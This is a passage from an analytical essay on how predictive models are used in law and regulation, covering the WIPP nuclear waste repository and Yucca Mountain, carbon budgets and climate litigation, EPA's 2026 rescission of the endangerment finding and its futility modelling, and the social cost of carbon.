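WIPP's forecast covers a shorter period, and the geological argument for the site is easier to make. Workers place the waste in rooms about 650 metres down in a salt bed, and over time the salt creeps inwards and encloses it. The main limit is on the total radioactivity that escapes over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding that limit must be less than one in ten, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be less than one in 1,000. EPA judges compliance by the same "reasonable expectation" standard.

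The Department of Energy's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate* (2026) reports a predicted release of zero if nobody disturbs the site. The scenarios that matter are those in which people drill into it. The predicted releases in these scenarios were slightly larger in the 2019 assessment than in the 2014 one, but still within the limits.

Congress requires EPA to recertify the plant every five years. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* lists the first certification in 1998 and renewals in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. In 2023 EPA agreed to count the five years from the date it last declared an application complete. The next application is therefore due by 26 November 2026, more than seven years after the previous one.

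Recertification resembles the lifelong evaluation that the National Research Council committee wanted. The department updates its waste inventory, the layout and the parameters, and EPA runs its own tests of how much the results depend on uncertain inputs. But EPA can't check predicted releases against actual ones, because the model predicts none from a sealed and undisturbed site. Although critics can comment, EPA (2017) stated that courts can't review a recertification, so the safeguards from the court cases don't apply.

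EPA's *WIPP News* describes a dispute over plutonium, whose chemical form affects how readily it dissolves. EPA refuses to let the assessment use experiments with plutonium and magnetite, an iron mineral, because they are "inconsistent with the WIPP conceptual model". EPA may well be right, since an experiment under the wrong conditions is poor evidence. But this reasoning also means that new data count only if they fit the accepted understanding of the repository, and at Yucca Mountain the accepted understanding turned out to be wrong.

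### What the 2014 release tested

On 5 February 2014 a truck caught fire underground at WIPP. Nine days later, a chemical reaction in a waste container from Los Alamos released radioactive material, and the plant buried no more waste until January 2017.

The release provided almost no evidence about how well closed salt holds plutonium, though people sometimes cite it as proof that the forecast failed. The performance assessment covers the 10,000 years after the repository closes, when the salt should have sealed the waste in, and the accident happened in an open mine with working ventilation. It showed that the operators knew too little about what was in their containers and handled the emergency poorly.

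Contamination changed the repository that analysts had to model. According to EPA's *Approval of Replacement Waste Panels 11 and 12* (2025), the plant lost space to contamination in two of its ten panels, which are groups of disposal rooms. The 2019 assessment had to allow for an abandoned panel and for four others without the planned closures at their entrances.

The plant's short-term plans offer a more useful check. In 1997 the department expected to fill ten panels in 35 years. It now expects to need 19 panels and to keep burying waste until about 2083, some 50 years later than planned, even though the legal limit on volume hasn't changed. Two of the extra panels replace space lost to contamination and unstable ground. Much of the remaining error came from assuming that every container would arrive full and every stack would use all its space. These errors don't show that the 10,000-year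 forecast is wrong, because the salt's behaviour doesn't depend on how people pack drums. But most of the predicted releases come from future drilling, which does depend on people, and the department has not predicted human behaviour well over even a few decades.

### Is a million-year dose evidence of anything?

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who later co-wrote the *Science* paper against validation, argued in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) that geologists couldn't support the long-term predictions that permanent burial requires. She preferred to keep the waste for about a century in storage that people could monitor and reopen. On this view, a dose predicted for the year 800,000 mostly reflects the modelers' assumptions, even though it looks like a measurement. An accepted estimate for water at Yucca Mountain, for example, rose at least fivefold within a decade.

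Defenders reply that a performance assessment is a structured way to compare designs. It can show whether money is better spent on thicker canisters or titanium shields, and which measurement would most narrow the range of results. If the model overstates the water reaching every canister by the same factor, it may still rank two designs correctly even though both predicted doses are wrong.

This is a good defence of the calculation but only a partial defence of the rule. To get a licence, an applicant has to show a dose below 15 or 100 millirem, not just that one design is better than another. Errors that would cancel in a comparison of designs remain in the dose estimate. Even the comparison can fail, for instance if extra water corrodes one alloy quickly and barely affects another.

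The margin below the dose limits helps more. The department's 2008 licence application predicted peak average doses of about 0.24 millirem in the first 10,000 years and about 2 millirem over a million years, so the true doses could be some 50 times higher and still comply. An error as large as the one in the old percolation estimate would probably fit within that margin. But the model could also be missing a whole process, as ozone models were missing the one behind the Antarctic loss. If that process destroyed most of the canisters early, doses might exceed the limits.

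Critics also have to say what should happen to the waste instead. Spent fuel in surface storage needs guards and repairs for as long as it stays dangerous, and nobody can forecast whether those will continue for a million years either. Shrader-Frechette's proposal to store the waste for a century is a reasonable way to allow time for better evidence, but it leaves a later generation to make the same decision.

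### Where the two sites stand

The Department of Energy tried to withdraw its Yucca Mountain application in 2010 without citing a technical or safety problem, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The NRC suspended the proceedings the next year. Its staff concluded in 2014 that the application met the rules for the period after closure, but that finding didn't grant a licence, and no hearing settled Nevada's objections.

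Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the repository site, although the licensing case remains suspended and nobody has authorized construction. In summer 2026 the department signed preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for nuclear fuel and waste facilities. Nevada's senators then reintroduced a bill to repeal Yucca Mountain's status and end the licensing case, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'*. The million-year standard therefore remains in force, although the repository may never be built.

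WIPP was about 46% full in March 2026. EPA has approved panels 11 and 12, and the Department of Energy decided in August to dig seven more, according to its *Amended Record of Decision* (2026). New Mexico, which issues a separate permit for hazardous waste, wants to influence what goes into them. KANW's *New Mexico environment officials mandate more legacy nuclear waste at WIPP* (2026) reports that the state's draft permit revision would reserve 55% of the disposal volume for old waste from Los Alamos through 2031 and 75% from 2032. A final decision is expected in the autumn.

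## Climate models in emission targets and in the US endangerment finding

Governments use climate models to set emission targets and to decide whether greenhouse gases are dangerous. A target is a number, so an error in the model changes how much people may emit. A finding of danger requires only good reason to expect harm, so it can still hold if the model has a sizeable error. In 2026 EPA also ran climate models to argue that regulating was pointless.

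### From a temperature limit to a carbon budget

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. A temperature limit doesn't tell a power company what to do, so scientists convert it into a remaining carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. They can do this because the warming from carbon dioxide is almost proportional to the total ever emitted, whenever people emitted it. The calculation is:

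budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases − warming after emissions stop) / warming per tonne of CO2 − correction for Earth-system feedbacks

The last term covers processes that the rest of the formula leaves out, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost.

Forster et al. (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, give the latest values for calculating how much more carbon dioxide can be emitted with an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. They estimate human-caused warming at 1.24°C, averaged over 2016–2025, and expect other gases to add another 0.10°C. Their central estimate for further warming after emissions stop is zero. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. At about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the remaining limit is about 356 billion tonnes.

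This figure is measured from the middle of the decade, and people emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those emissions and another 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks leaves about 136 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, presumably because the inputs here are rounded. At the present rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that amount would last a little over three years.

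The divisor is the least certain of these physical quantities. In 2021 the IPCC gave it a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, and the budget changes as follows if everything else stays the same:

| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes | Budget from 2026, in billion tonnes | Years at present emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27°C | 373 | 8.9 |
| 0.45°C | 136 | 3.2 |
| 0.63°C | 34 | 0.8 |

The divisor varies by a factor of 2.3, but the budget varies by a factor of 11 because the same 220 billion tonnes is subtracted whether the starting amount is large or small. With a limit of 2°C and the same inputs, the budget would vary by a factor of only 2.7. The relative uncertainty in a carbon budget therefore grows as the world uses it up.

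An error of a hundredth of a degree in the estimate of past warming also changes the carbon budget by 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. The allowance for other gases assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions will roughly halve and sulphur dioxide emissions will fall by about 80%. Cutting sulphur dioxide adds some warming because the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight. Depending on how much these emissions fall, the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the total. For strict temperature limits and high odds of staying within them, some versions of the calculation produce a negative budget, meaning that people have already emitted too much.

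The estimate also changes with the science. It has shrunk by about 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's figure for the start of 2020. Emissions account for some 250 billion of that, and revisions to the science for most of the rest. Within six years, a law that fixed the IPCC's figure would have been wrong by almost three years of global emissions, even after subtracting what had been emitted.

The carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes is an estimate rather than a measurement, but it is still useful. Past projections of a related quantity, the ratio of warming to forcing, were reasonably accurate, and a simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, so it should pass 1.5°C around 2030.

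### What courts have done with the budgets

A global emissions budget doesn't bind any country until someone divides it among countries, and physics doesn't determine how to divide it. Germany's share would be much larger if the budget were divided by population than if countries with high past emissions received less.

In March 2021, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by young people and others to a 2019 law that required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but gave little detail about later years. The government's environmental advisers had estimated a national CO2 budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. They chose a warming limit of 1.75°C, a two-thirds chance of meeting it, and a division of the global budget by population.

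The judges thought this figure too uncertain to prove that the 2030 target was unconstitutional, but well founded enough that they had to take it into account. The law would have let the country use up most of the budget by 2030, leaving people in the following decades to face drastic restrictions, so the court told parliament to specify how emissions would fall after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

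This was a good use of an uncertain number, because Germany would have needed a plan for the 2030s even if the advisers' budget had been wrong by billions of tonnes. An error that large would have made a great difference to a court deciding whether 55% was enough.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who said that heatwaves threatened their health. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because the country had never quantified its emission limits through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. The government had argued that there was no established method for calculating a single country's budget. The court rejected this argument and required states to quantify their limits, but it didn't endorse a particular method or number, and it left states wide freedom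 over how to cut emissions.

The International Court of Justice dealt less with specific figures in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It treated 1.5°C as the main goal the Paris parties had agreed on, and the IPCC's reports as the best available science. It said that national plans must be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal, but it didn't assign countries emissions budgets, and advisory opinions aren't binding. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim* quotes the court's view that the risks grow "with every increment of global warming", a view that depends only on the direction of the effect.

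Judges have occasionally ordered a specific cut in emissions. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The lower courts had taken the figure from the bottom of the IPCC's 25–40% range for developed countries. Using the lowest figure allowed for some of the uncertainty, although the range depended on judgements about how to divide the cuts among countries.

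### What the 2009 finding needed from models

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and told EPA to decide on scientific grounds whether greenhouse gases from new vehicles meet this test.

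In December 2009, EPA issued what became known as the endangerment finding. It concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger the public and, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), that emissions from transport contribute to the problem. By EPA's estimate, the vehicles it considered produced 4.3% of annual global greenhouse gas emissions.

The endangerment finding relied on three kinds of evidence for human influence on the climate. The first was physical theory, since greenhouse gases absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space. The second was observation, including records of past climates that suggested recent warming was unusual. The third was climate models, which reproduced the observed pattern of warming only when modellers included human emissions. EPA took most of this evidence from assessments by the IPCC, the National Research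 Council and the US government's climate research programme.

Climate models contributed to EPA's endangerment finding, especially by projecting future harm, but EPA also had evidence from physics and temperature measurements that didn't depend on them. Even if the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide were half the best estimate, EPA could still reasonably expect harm. With today's inputs, however, the same change would more than triple the carbon budget for 1.5°C.

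Companies and several states sued, arguing that the science was too uncertain, that EPA had handed its judgement over to outside bodies, and that it had never said how much warming was dangerous. The D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). The judges found the scientific record substantial and held that EPA could rely on published assessments, because it did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it considered a scientific question. They also held that the statute was precautionary, so some uncertainty was acceptable and EPA needed no numerical threshold. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

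### How EPA withdrew the finding

In August 2025 EPA proposed to rescind the finding, partly on scientific grounds. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* explains that the proposal relied on a report by five scientists for the Department of Energy and called some of the 2009 assumptions "unduly pessimistic". The National Academy of Sciences disputed this and said the evidence had become stronger. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the government had broken the law on advisory committees when it convened the five scientists.

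Two weeks later EPA announced the final rule, which left out the scientific argument. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) notes that the agency's head "continues to harbor concerns" about the science but makes no new finding on it. The rule repeals every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles and took effect in April.

EPA relied mainly on the wording of the statute. The agency now reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that act by changing the global climate. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. With both arguments, EPA avoided a dispute over evidence, a tactic that *Loper Bright* also made more attractive to companies.

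EPA also argued that vehicle standards are futile because they would make no meaningful difference to the climate, a prediction it supported with models.

### The futility calculation

EPA first projected the exhaust emissions of all cars and trucks on US roads, old and new, from 2027. It took world emissions from SSP2-4.5, a middle-of-the-road scenario. Then it ran FaIR, a simplified climate model, with and without the US vehicle emissions. It used a second model, BRICK, to convert the difference in temperature into a difference in sea level. Because standards wouldn't eliminate all emissions, EPA also halved the results as an illustration.

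| Effect avoided | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, all vehicle emissions removed | 0.013°C | 0.037°C |
| Warming, half removed | 0.007°C | 0.019°C |
| Sea level rise, all removed | 0.09 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Sea level rise, half removed | 0.05 cm | 0.7 cm |

The 95% range for warming by 2100, with all vehicle emissions removed, is 0.024–0.054°C. For sea level it is much wider, 0.39–4.77 cm. (At one point EPA gives 0.013°C as the effect by 2100, apparently a slip for the 2050 figure.)

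In this scenario, the world warms by a further 1.28°C between 2027 and 2100, and US vehicles account for about 3% of that. EPA called their contribution "de minimis", a legal term for something too small to matter. It said that the effect is too small to measure, and that global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the vehicles' contribution.

The temperature figure is reasonable. Columbia Law School reports that the rule projects US vehicle emissions of 1,630 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2027, 1,390 million in 2050 and 1,380 million in 2100. Joining these points with straight lines gives a total of about 104 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would cause 0.047°C of warming, somewhat above EPA's central estimate but well within its range.

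EPA's comparison is a poor test of whether emissions matter. Those 104 billion tonnes equal 80% of the world's remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. Emitting the entire budget would raise the temperature by only about 0.06°C, less than half of the variation that EPA used for comparison, so by EPA's test, missing the Paris goal by that much would not matter. If 35 sources of the same size each went unregulated for the same reason, together they could cause all of the projected warming.

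An effect that is hard to measure can still be harmful. EPA limits chemicals such as ethylene oxide because of cancer risks that a survey of people living nearby might never detect. An agency that required each rule to have a detectable effect on global temperature records would have trouble justifying any climate measure.

EPA's better argument is that the standards achieve little by themselves. Cutting soot from American trucks protects people who live near American roads whatever other countries do, but cutting carbon dioxide does little for anyone unless many others cut it too. Columbia Law School responds that in 2007 the Supreme Court called the contribution of US vehicles "meaningful" and saw value in incremental steps. But the court was deciding a somewhat different question, whether Massachusetts had the right to sue.

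EPA also said that it doubted the climate models and used them only to help illustrate its point. An agency can reasonably argue from a model it distrusts to show opponents that their own model doesn't support them. But EPA also treated futility as an independent reason to repeal the standards. That argument requires the models to be right, or at least not to understate the standards' effect, and models too uncertain to justify a rule can't be relied on for that.

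### The complaint that nobody could comment

Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration of EPA’s Final Rule* (2026), which 15 other groups joined, points out that the proposal had made a different argument for futility, taken from the Energy Department report. That argument compared an estimate that removing emissions from cars and vans would reduce the warming trend by about 3% with a 15% margin of error in measuring the trend. The temperature and sea-level modelling, the halved scenario and the new yardsticks first appeared in the final rule. EPA had used its two vehicle-emission models in the proposal, but only to estimate the effects of the repeal.

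The groups say that they would have objected to several choices:

- EPA started in 2027, so its baseline already included 15 years of reductions due to the standards it was calling futile.
- It assumed that vehicle emissions stay flat after 2055, although it expected people to keep driving more until at least 2060.
- It apparently counted only carbon dioxide and left out the other greenhouse gases from exhausts.
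- It used 1% of the total effect as one threshold for "de minimis", but the vast majority of its modelled results exceed 1% even after it halves them.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the first is partly a matter of definition. A regulator deciding whether to keep a standard should care more about future emissions than past ones. But the cleaner engines already on sale may exist because of the standard, and without it manufacturers could go back to cheaper ones.

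EPA replied that it did the modelling to evaluate comments, and that commenters who had run climate models got similar temperatures. This weakens the complaint about temperature. But according to Earthjustice, no commenter had modelled sea level, and EPA had said elsewhere that the comment period isn't for responding to other people's comments. In *McLouth*, the D.C. Circuit was unsympathetic when EPA offered to discuss a model only after relying on it. Here, the repeal could still survive on EPA's reading of the statute, even if the agency lost on the model.

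The case is at an early stage. Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) shows that 17 health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the rule. Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, and a dozen local governments sued in March. On 5 October 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule during the case or to pause the case while EPA considers the petitions for reconsideration. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments.

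In refusing to suspend the rule, the court found only that the young people who requested the suspension hadn't met the strict conditions for one. They had argued mainly from religious freedom and the Fifth Amendment, so we can infer little about the calculation from the refusal.

Even some commentators who sympathize with EPA expect it to have difficulty in court. Reason's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* argues that *Massachusetts v. EPA* rules out EPA's reading of the statute, although its author once drafted a brief for that reading. Pielke, in *Making Sense of the EPA Endangerment Finding Rule*, gives the rule "a good chance of being struck down", but adds that it might be close.

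### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate models need an assumption about how much people will emit. Pielke is one of the critics of a much-used scenario called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases and other influences add 8.5 W/m² of forcing by 2100. It assumes that coal use will grow to roughly five times its present level by the end of the century. In the IPCC's 2021 report, an updated version leads to about 4.4°C of warming by then, compared with 2.7°C for the scenario that EPA used in its futility calculation.

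Many researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", and studies of floods, crops and deaths often presented its results as what would happen without new policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather, who led the audit of past climate projections, and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because coal use was no longer growing at the rate the scenario required and clean energy had become much cheaper. Other scientists replied that the scenario had matched total emissions closely up to 2020, and that feedbacks from forests and soils could add carbon that the other scenarios missed.

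The match up to 2020 is weak evidence because the scenarios had barely begun to diverge, just as the two lake curves couldn't be separated with ten years of readings. The point about feedbacks is better, but it supports using RCP8.5 as a test of what could go wrong, not as a forecast. Scientists also have good reasons to run RCP8.5 however unlikely it is, because a very strong forcing makes it easier to see how a model responds.

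President Trump brought the dispute into administrative law in May 2025 with an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order criticizes federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and calls its assumptions highly unlikely. It requires agencies to make the data and models behind influential findings public and to explain their uncertainties. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant to the decision.

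The criticism of the label is fair, and so is the demand for openness, though that demand is hard to reconcile with EPA's disclosing its futility model only in the final rule. Restricting unlikely scenarios is harder to defend as a general principle, because a rare disaster can dominate the average outcome, as it can at Yucca Mountain. The order also puts political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations, and many scientists objected that officials could use this power against findings they disliked.

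Researchers have since designed seven new scenarios for the next international comparison of climate models. They excluded emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, which they judged implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper and climate policy has spread. They also raised the lower end of the emissions range because the world has not made the early cuts that the most optimistic older scenarios assumed.

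These changes affect some legal uses more than others. Studies of harm that relied on RCP8.5 need redoing or at least relabelling. The 2009 finding predates the scenario, so it can't have depended on it. The carbon budget hardly depends on it either, because it is the remaining allowed warming divided by the warming per tonne, regardless of total emissions. EPA's percentage depends heavily on what everyone else emits. If the 0.037°C from US vehicles stays about the same, it is 1.2% of a further 3°C of warming but 7.4% of a further 0.5°C, so regulating US vehicles would look less worthwhile the more other countries emitted.

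### Local projections

Winsberg's warning about detailed regional projections has a well-known precedent in Britain. In 2009 the government-backed project UKCP09 published probabilities for temperature and rainfall in 25-kilometre squares across the country, decade by decade to the end of the century. Planners could look up, for instance, how likely a given amount of summer warming was in their area.

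The philosopher Roman Frigg, with Leonard Smith and David Stainforth, argued that UKCP09's probabilities weren't good enough to base decisions on. UKCP09 estimated its main model's errors partly by comparing it with other climate models, but that comparison can't reveal errors they all share. The regional model also took its conditions from a global one, so its finer grid could not correct errors in the global model's winds or storm tracks. The producers had acknowledged many of these limits, but a map of probabilities looks much more certain than the accompanying caveats suggest.

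Defenders of climate targets can accept that models may get regional climate wrong, because a carbon budget uses only the ratio of global warming to total emissions. The endangerment finding needed somewhat more, since people suffer from local weather rather than a global average, but EPA only had to show that serious harm somewhere was reasonably likely.

The reply is weaker when someone has to justify the limit itself. Governments chose 1.5°C over 2°C largely because of the expected difference in heatwaves, flooding and damage to reefs. Courts have mostly avoided having to justify the limit by taking it from the Paris Agreement as a political decision, but a legislature choosing its own limit would have to justify it.

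Opponents of the futility argument also use overly precise figures. Columbia Law School estimates that 0.037°C of warming would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented extreme heat, or roughly 1.3 billion people per degree. The estimate is useful because a small average can hide a lot of suffering, but its third digit implies much more knowledge than anyone has about where people will live in 2100 and how hot it will get there.

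Local projections matter most for rules about adapting to climate change, such as building codes, flood zones and sea wall heights. A city engineer can't rely on the global average, or wait for better models if the old drains already overflow. She can still check whether a design would cope with the wettest and driest futures the models produce, which requires less of the models than calculating an exact probability for her area.

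## The social cost of carbon

A carbon budget converts a temperature limit into tonnes of carbon dioxide. An agency that has to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits must also convert tonnes into dollars, which it does with the social cost of carbon. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) defines this as the monetary value of the net harm to society from emitting one metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. EPA's calculation runs to 2300.

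The social cost of carbon is not binding by itself, but it can determine whether a rule goes ahead. Suppose an efficiency standard for refrigerators would cost $100 million, save $80 million of electricity and prevent a million tonnes of emissions. The US government has used prices of both $7 and $36 a tonne. The standard would fail a cost-benefit test at the lower price, with benefits of $87 million, but pass at the higher one, with benefits of $116 million.

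### From one tonne to a price

The calculation has four steps:

1. Economists project the world's population, income and emissions.
2. They run a climate model twice, once with those emissions and once with a little extra carbon dioxide. The difference is the added warming.
3. They apply a damage function, an equation that turns a change in climate into a loss of income or welfare, to both runs and subtract.
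4. They discount each year's extra loss to its value today, and add up the results.

A simplified version shows the sizes involved. Take a world that earns $100 trillion a year and has warmed by 2°C, with this damage function:

loss (% of income) = 0.3 × warming²

At 2°C of warming, the loss is 1.2% of income and the curve's slope is 1.2% of income per degree, or $1.2 trillion a year per degree. Warming is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, so one tonne adds 0.00000000000045°C and costs the world about 54 cents a year. Over 280 years that comes to $151 without discounting, $27 with a discount rate of 2%, $18 at 3% and $8 at 7%. The official figures are mostly higher, partly because income and warming both grow in the official calculations.

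### Discounting

The value today of a future loss is:

present value = loss / (1 + discount rate)^years

| A loss of $1,000 in | at 2% | at 3% | at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $372 | $228 | $34 |
| 100 years | $138 | $52 | $1.15 |
| 200 years | $19 | $2.71 | about a tenth of a cent |

At a discount rate of 7%, an error in the forecast for the year 2200 hardly changes the social cost of carbon, because damage that far in the future is discounted to almost nothing. The same error matters far more at 2%. A low rate therefore gives more weight both to future generations and to the part of the forecast that is hardest to test.

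EPA's 2023 calculation sets the rate with a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ measures how much people prefer well-being now to well-being later. With ρ at 0.2%, η at 1.2 and growth of 1.5%, the discount rate is 2%. If growth is only 0.5%, the discount rate falls to 0.8%, because future people will be poorer than they would be with faster growth, and a given loss will hurt them more.

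Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later generations' well-being merely because it comes later. EPA relies mainly on market interest rates to set its discount rate, because they show how people trade present against future consumption. But nobody trades safe loans that last as long as the effects of climate change, and people who aren't born yet don't take part in the market. Because the 2% rate is partly a choice about what we owe to other people, a post-audit in 2300 couldn't show that it was wrong, as it could for the damage function.

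### Where damage functions come from

From 2010 the US government estimated the social cost of carbon with three models that economists had built in the early 1990s: William Nordhaus's DICE, Richard Tol's FUND and Chris Hope's PAGE. Their damage functions were simple curves fitted to a limited set of studies, with assumptions where evidence was missing. FUND added up 14 kinds of damage, while DICE used one overall curve. Once warming passed a threshold between 2°C and 4°C, PAGE also allowed for a sudden, permanent loss, for example from extreme melting of Greenland's ice.

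In 2023 EPA replaced them with three newer damage functions and averaged the results. One adds up estimates for nearly 25,000 regions, another works country by country, and the third combines 20 earlier studies into a single curve.

The regional version has the best evidence behind it. Its estimate of deaths from heat and cold is based on records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's people. Comparing hotter and cooler years in the same place gave the effect of temperature, and comparing hotter and cooler places showed how people adapt. Indian records didn't give ages and so couldn't be used to fit the model, but they were used to test it, and its predictions for India proved somewhat cautious. This kind of validation against independent data is unusual for a damage function.

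But it tested the model in a new place, not in a warmer world. A hot city today can buy food from cooler regions and has had generations to adapt. Cities may have neither advantage when every region warms within a century. Human-caused warming has so far reached 1.37°C. In EPA's simulations, a significant share of the temperature increases between now and 2300 exceed 4°C, and a significant part of the discounted damage comes after 2100. Nobody has checked a damage function at that level of warming, because no modern economy has experienced it. EPA acknowledges that the functions "need to extrapolate beyond warming levels or locations studied".

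How much this matters depends on the shape of the curve. Replace the damage function above with one that rises with the cube of warming, set to give the same 1.2% loss at 2°C:

| Warming | Loss, squared | Loss, cubed |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| 2°C | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4°C | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 6°C | 10.8% | 32.4% |

The curves differ by only 0.15% of income at 1°C, a gap easily hidden by normal economic fluctuations, but by more than a fifth of world income at 6°C. The two lake curves presented the same problem, but here nobody knows of a mechanism that would determine which curve is right.

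The published studies are also not all independent, because economists often calibrate new damage functions to old estimates. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, whose 2017 review supplied EPA's third function, found 35 suitable studies and dropped 15 as duplicates.

According to EPA, all three functions omit damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification, the crossing of critical thresholds in nature or society, and most effects of changing rainfall. Each omission counts as zero, so EPA thinks its figures are probably too low. That is a reasonable guess, but the curve itself could be too high or too low, and that error could be larger than the effect of the omissions.

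### A damage estimate that did not last

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published an estimate of income losses from climate change in *Nature*. According to the press release, quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), the world was already committed to a 19% reduction by 2050, even if emissions were cut drastically from then on.

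The estimate depended on how long the effects of bad weather last. If a hot year lowers income by 1% and the economy then recovers, the loss lasts one year. If heat lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points every year, income after 50 years is 9.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Economists still disagree about how long such losses last.

In a critique published in *Nature* in August 2025, other researchers traced much of the result to faulty economic data for one country, Uzbekistan, in the late 1990s. According to a second critique, Kotz and his co-authors had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were and so understated the uncertainty. The three told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They corrected the data and methods, which reduced the estimated loss slightly and widened its range. *Nature* judged the changes too large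 for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), so the three withdrew the paper that December and planned to resubmit it.

By then central banks were using the estimate. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), through which they share climate scenarios, had built it into its latest long-term set. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to bear the news in mind and added that its scenarios "are not forecasts". That is true, but a bank that uses a scenario in a stress test needs the scenario's losses to be roughly the right size.

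In this episode, a damage estimate passed peer review and went into widely used official scenarios even though its result depended heavily on a few years of bad data from one country. Critics could find the fault because they could examine the historical data, but they can't check projections of the economy in 2200 the same way. The episode isn't direct evidence against EPA's figures, which were older than the paper and deliberately left out lasting effects on growth. Nor does it show that climate damage is small, since the revised estimate was still large.

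### The official US values

| Period | Central value per tonne of CO2 | Damage counted | Main discount rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $36 | worldwide | 3% |
| 2017–2020 | about $7 | US only | 3% and 7% |
| From 2021 | $51 | worldwide | 3% |
| From 2023 (EPA) | $190 | worldwide | 2% |
| From 2025 | none | none unless a statute requires it | none |

These are in dollars of different years, so the changes are approximate.

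A working group of federal agencies set the earliest of these values, and President Trump disbanded it in 2017. EPA then counted only damage within the United States and applied discount rates of 3% and 7%, but kept the same models and all the other assumptions. Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less*, an opinion piece critical of the change, puts the resulting value at $7 a tonne. The value therefore fell by roughly four-fifths because of decisions about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount future losses, not because of new evidence about the climate or the economy.

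One argument for counting only domestic damage is that Americans pay for American rules. But suppose every country did this, and a tonne of emissions caused $100 of damage spread equally over ten countries. Each country would refuse any cut costing more than $10 a tonne, although all ten would gain if they all made cuts costing up to $100.

President Biden revived the working group in 2021, and it temporarily restored the earlier global values, adjusted for inflation. EPA's $190 estimate followed two years later. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* attributes most of the increase to a lower discount rate and better science. EPA's estimate is sensitive to the discount rate, rising almost threefold from $120 at a starting rate of 2.5% to $340 at 1.5%.

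In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions, because the uncertainties were "too great" (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, 2025). If the law required a value, an agency was to do only the minimum needed to comply, normally counting only domestic effects and following White House guidance from 2003. No uniform figure replaced the $190.

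Clark listed eight uncertainties. Some are serious, such as the discount rate and the growth of every economy in the world. But the first was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and the physical models have a good record on that question.

### Two rulings about an uncertain price

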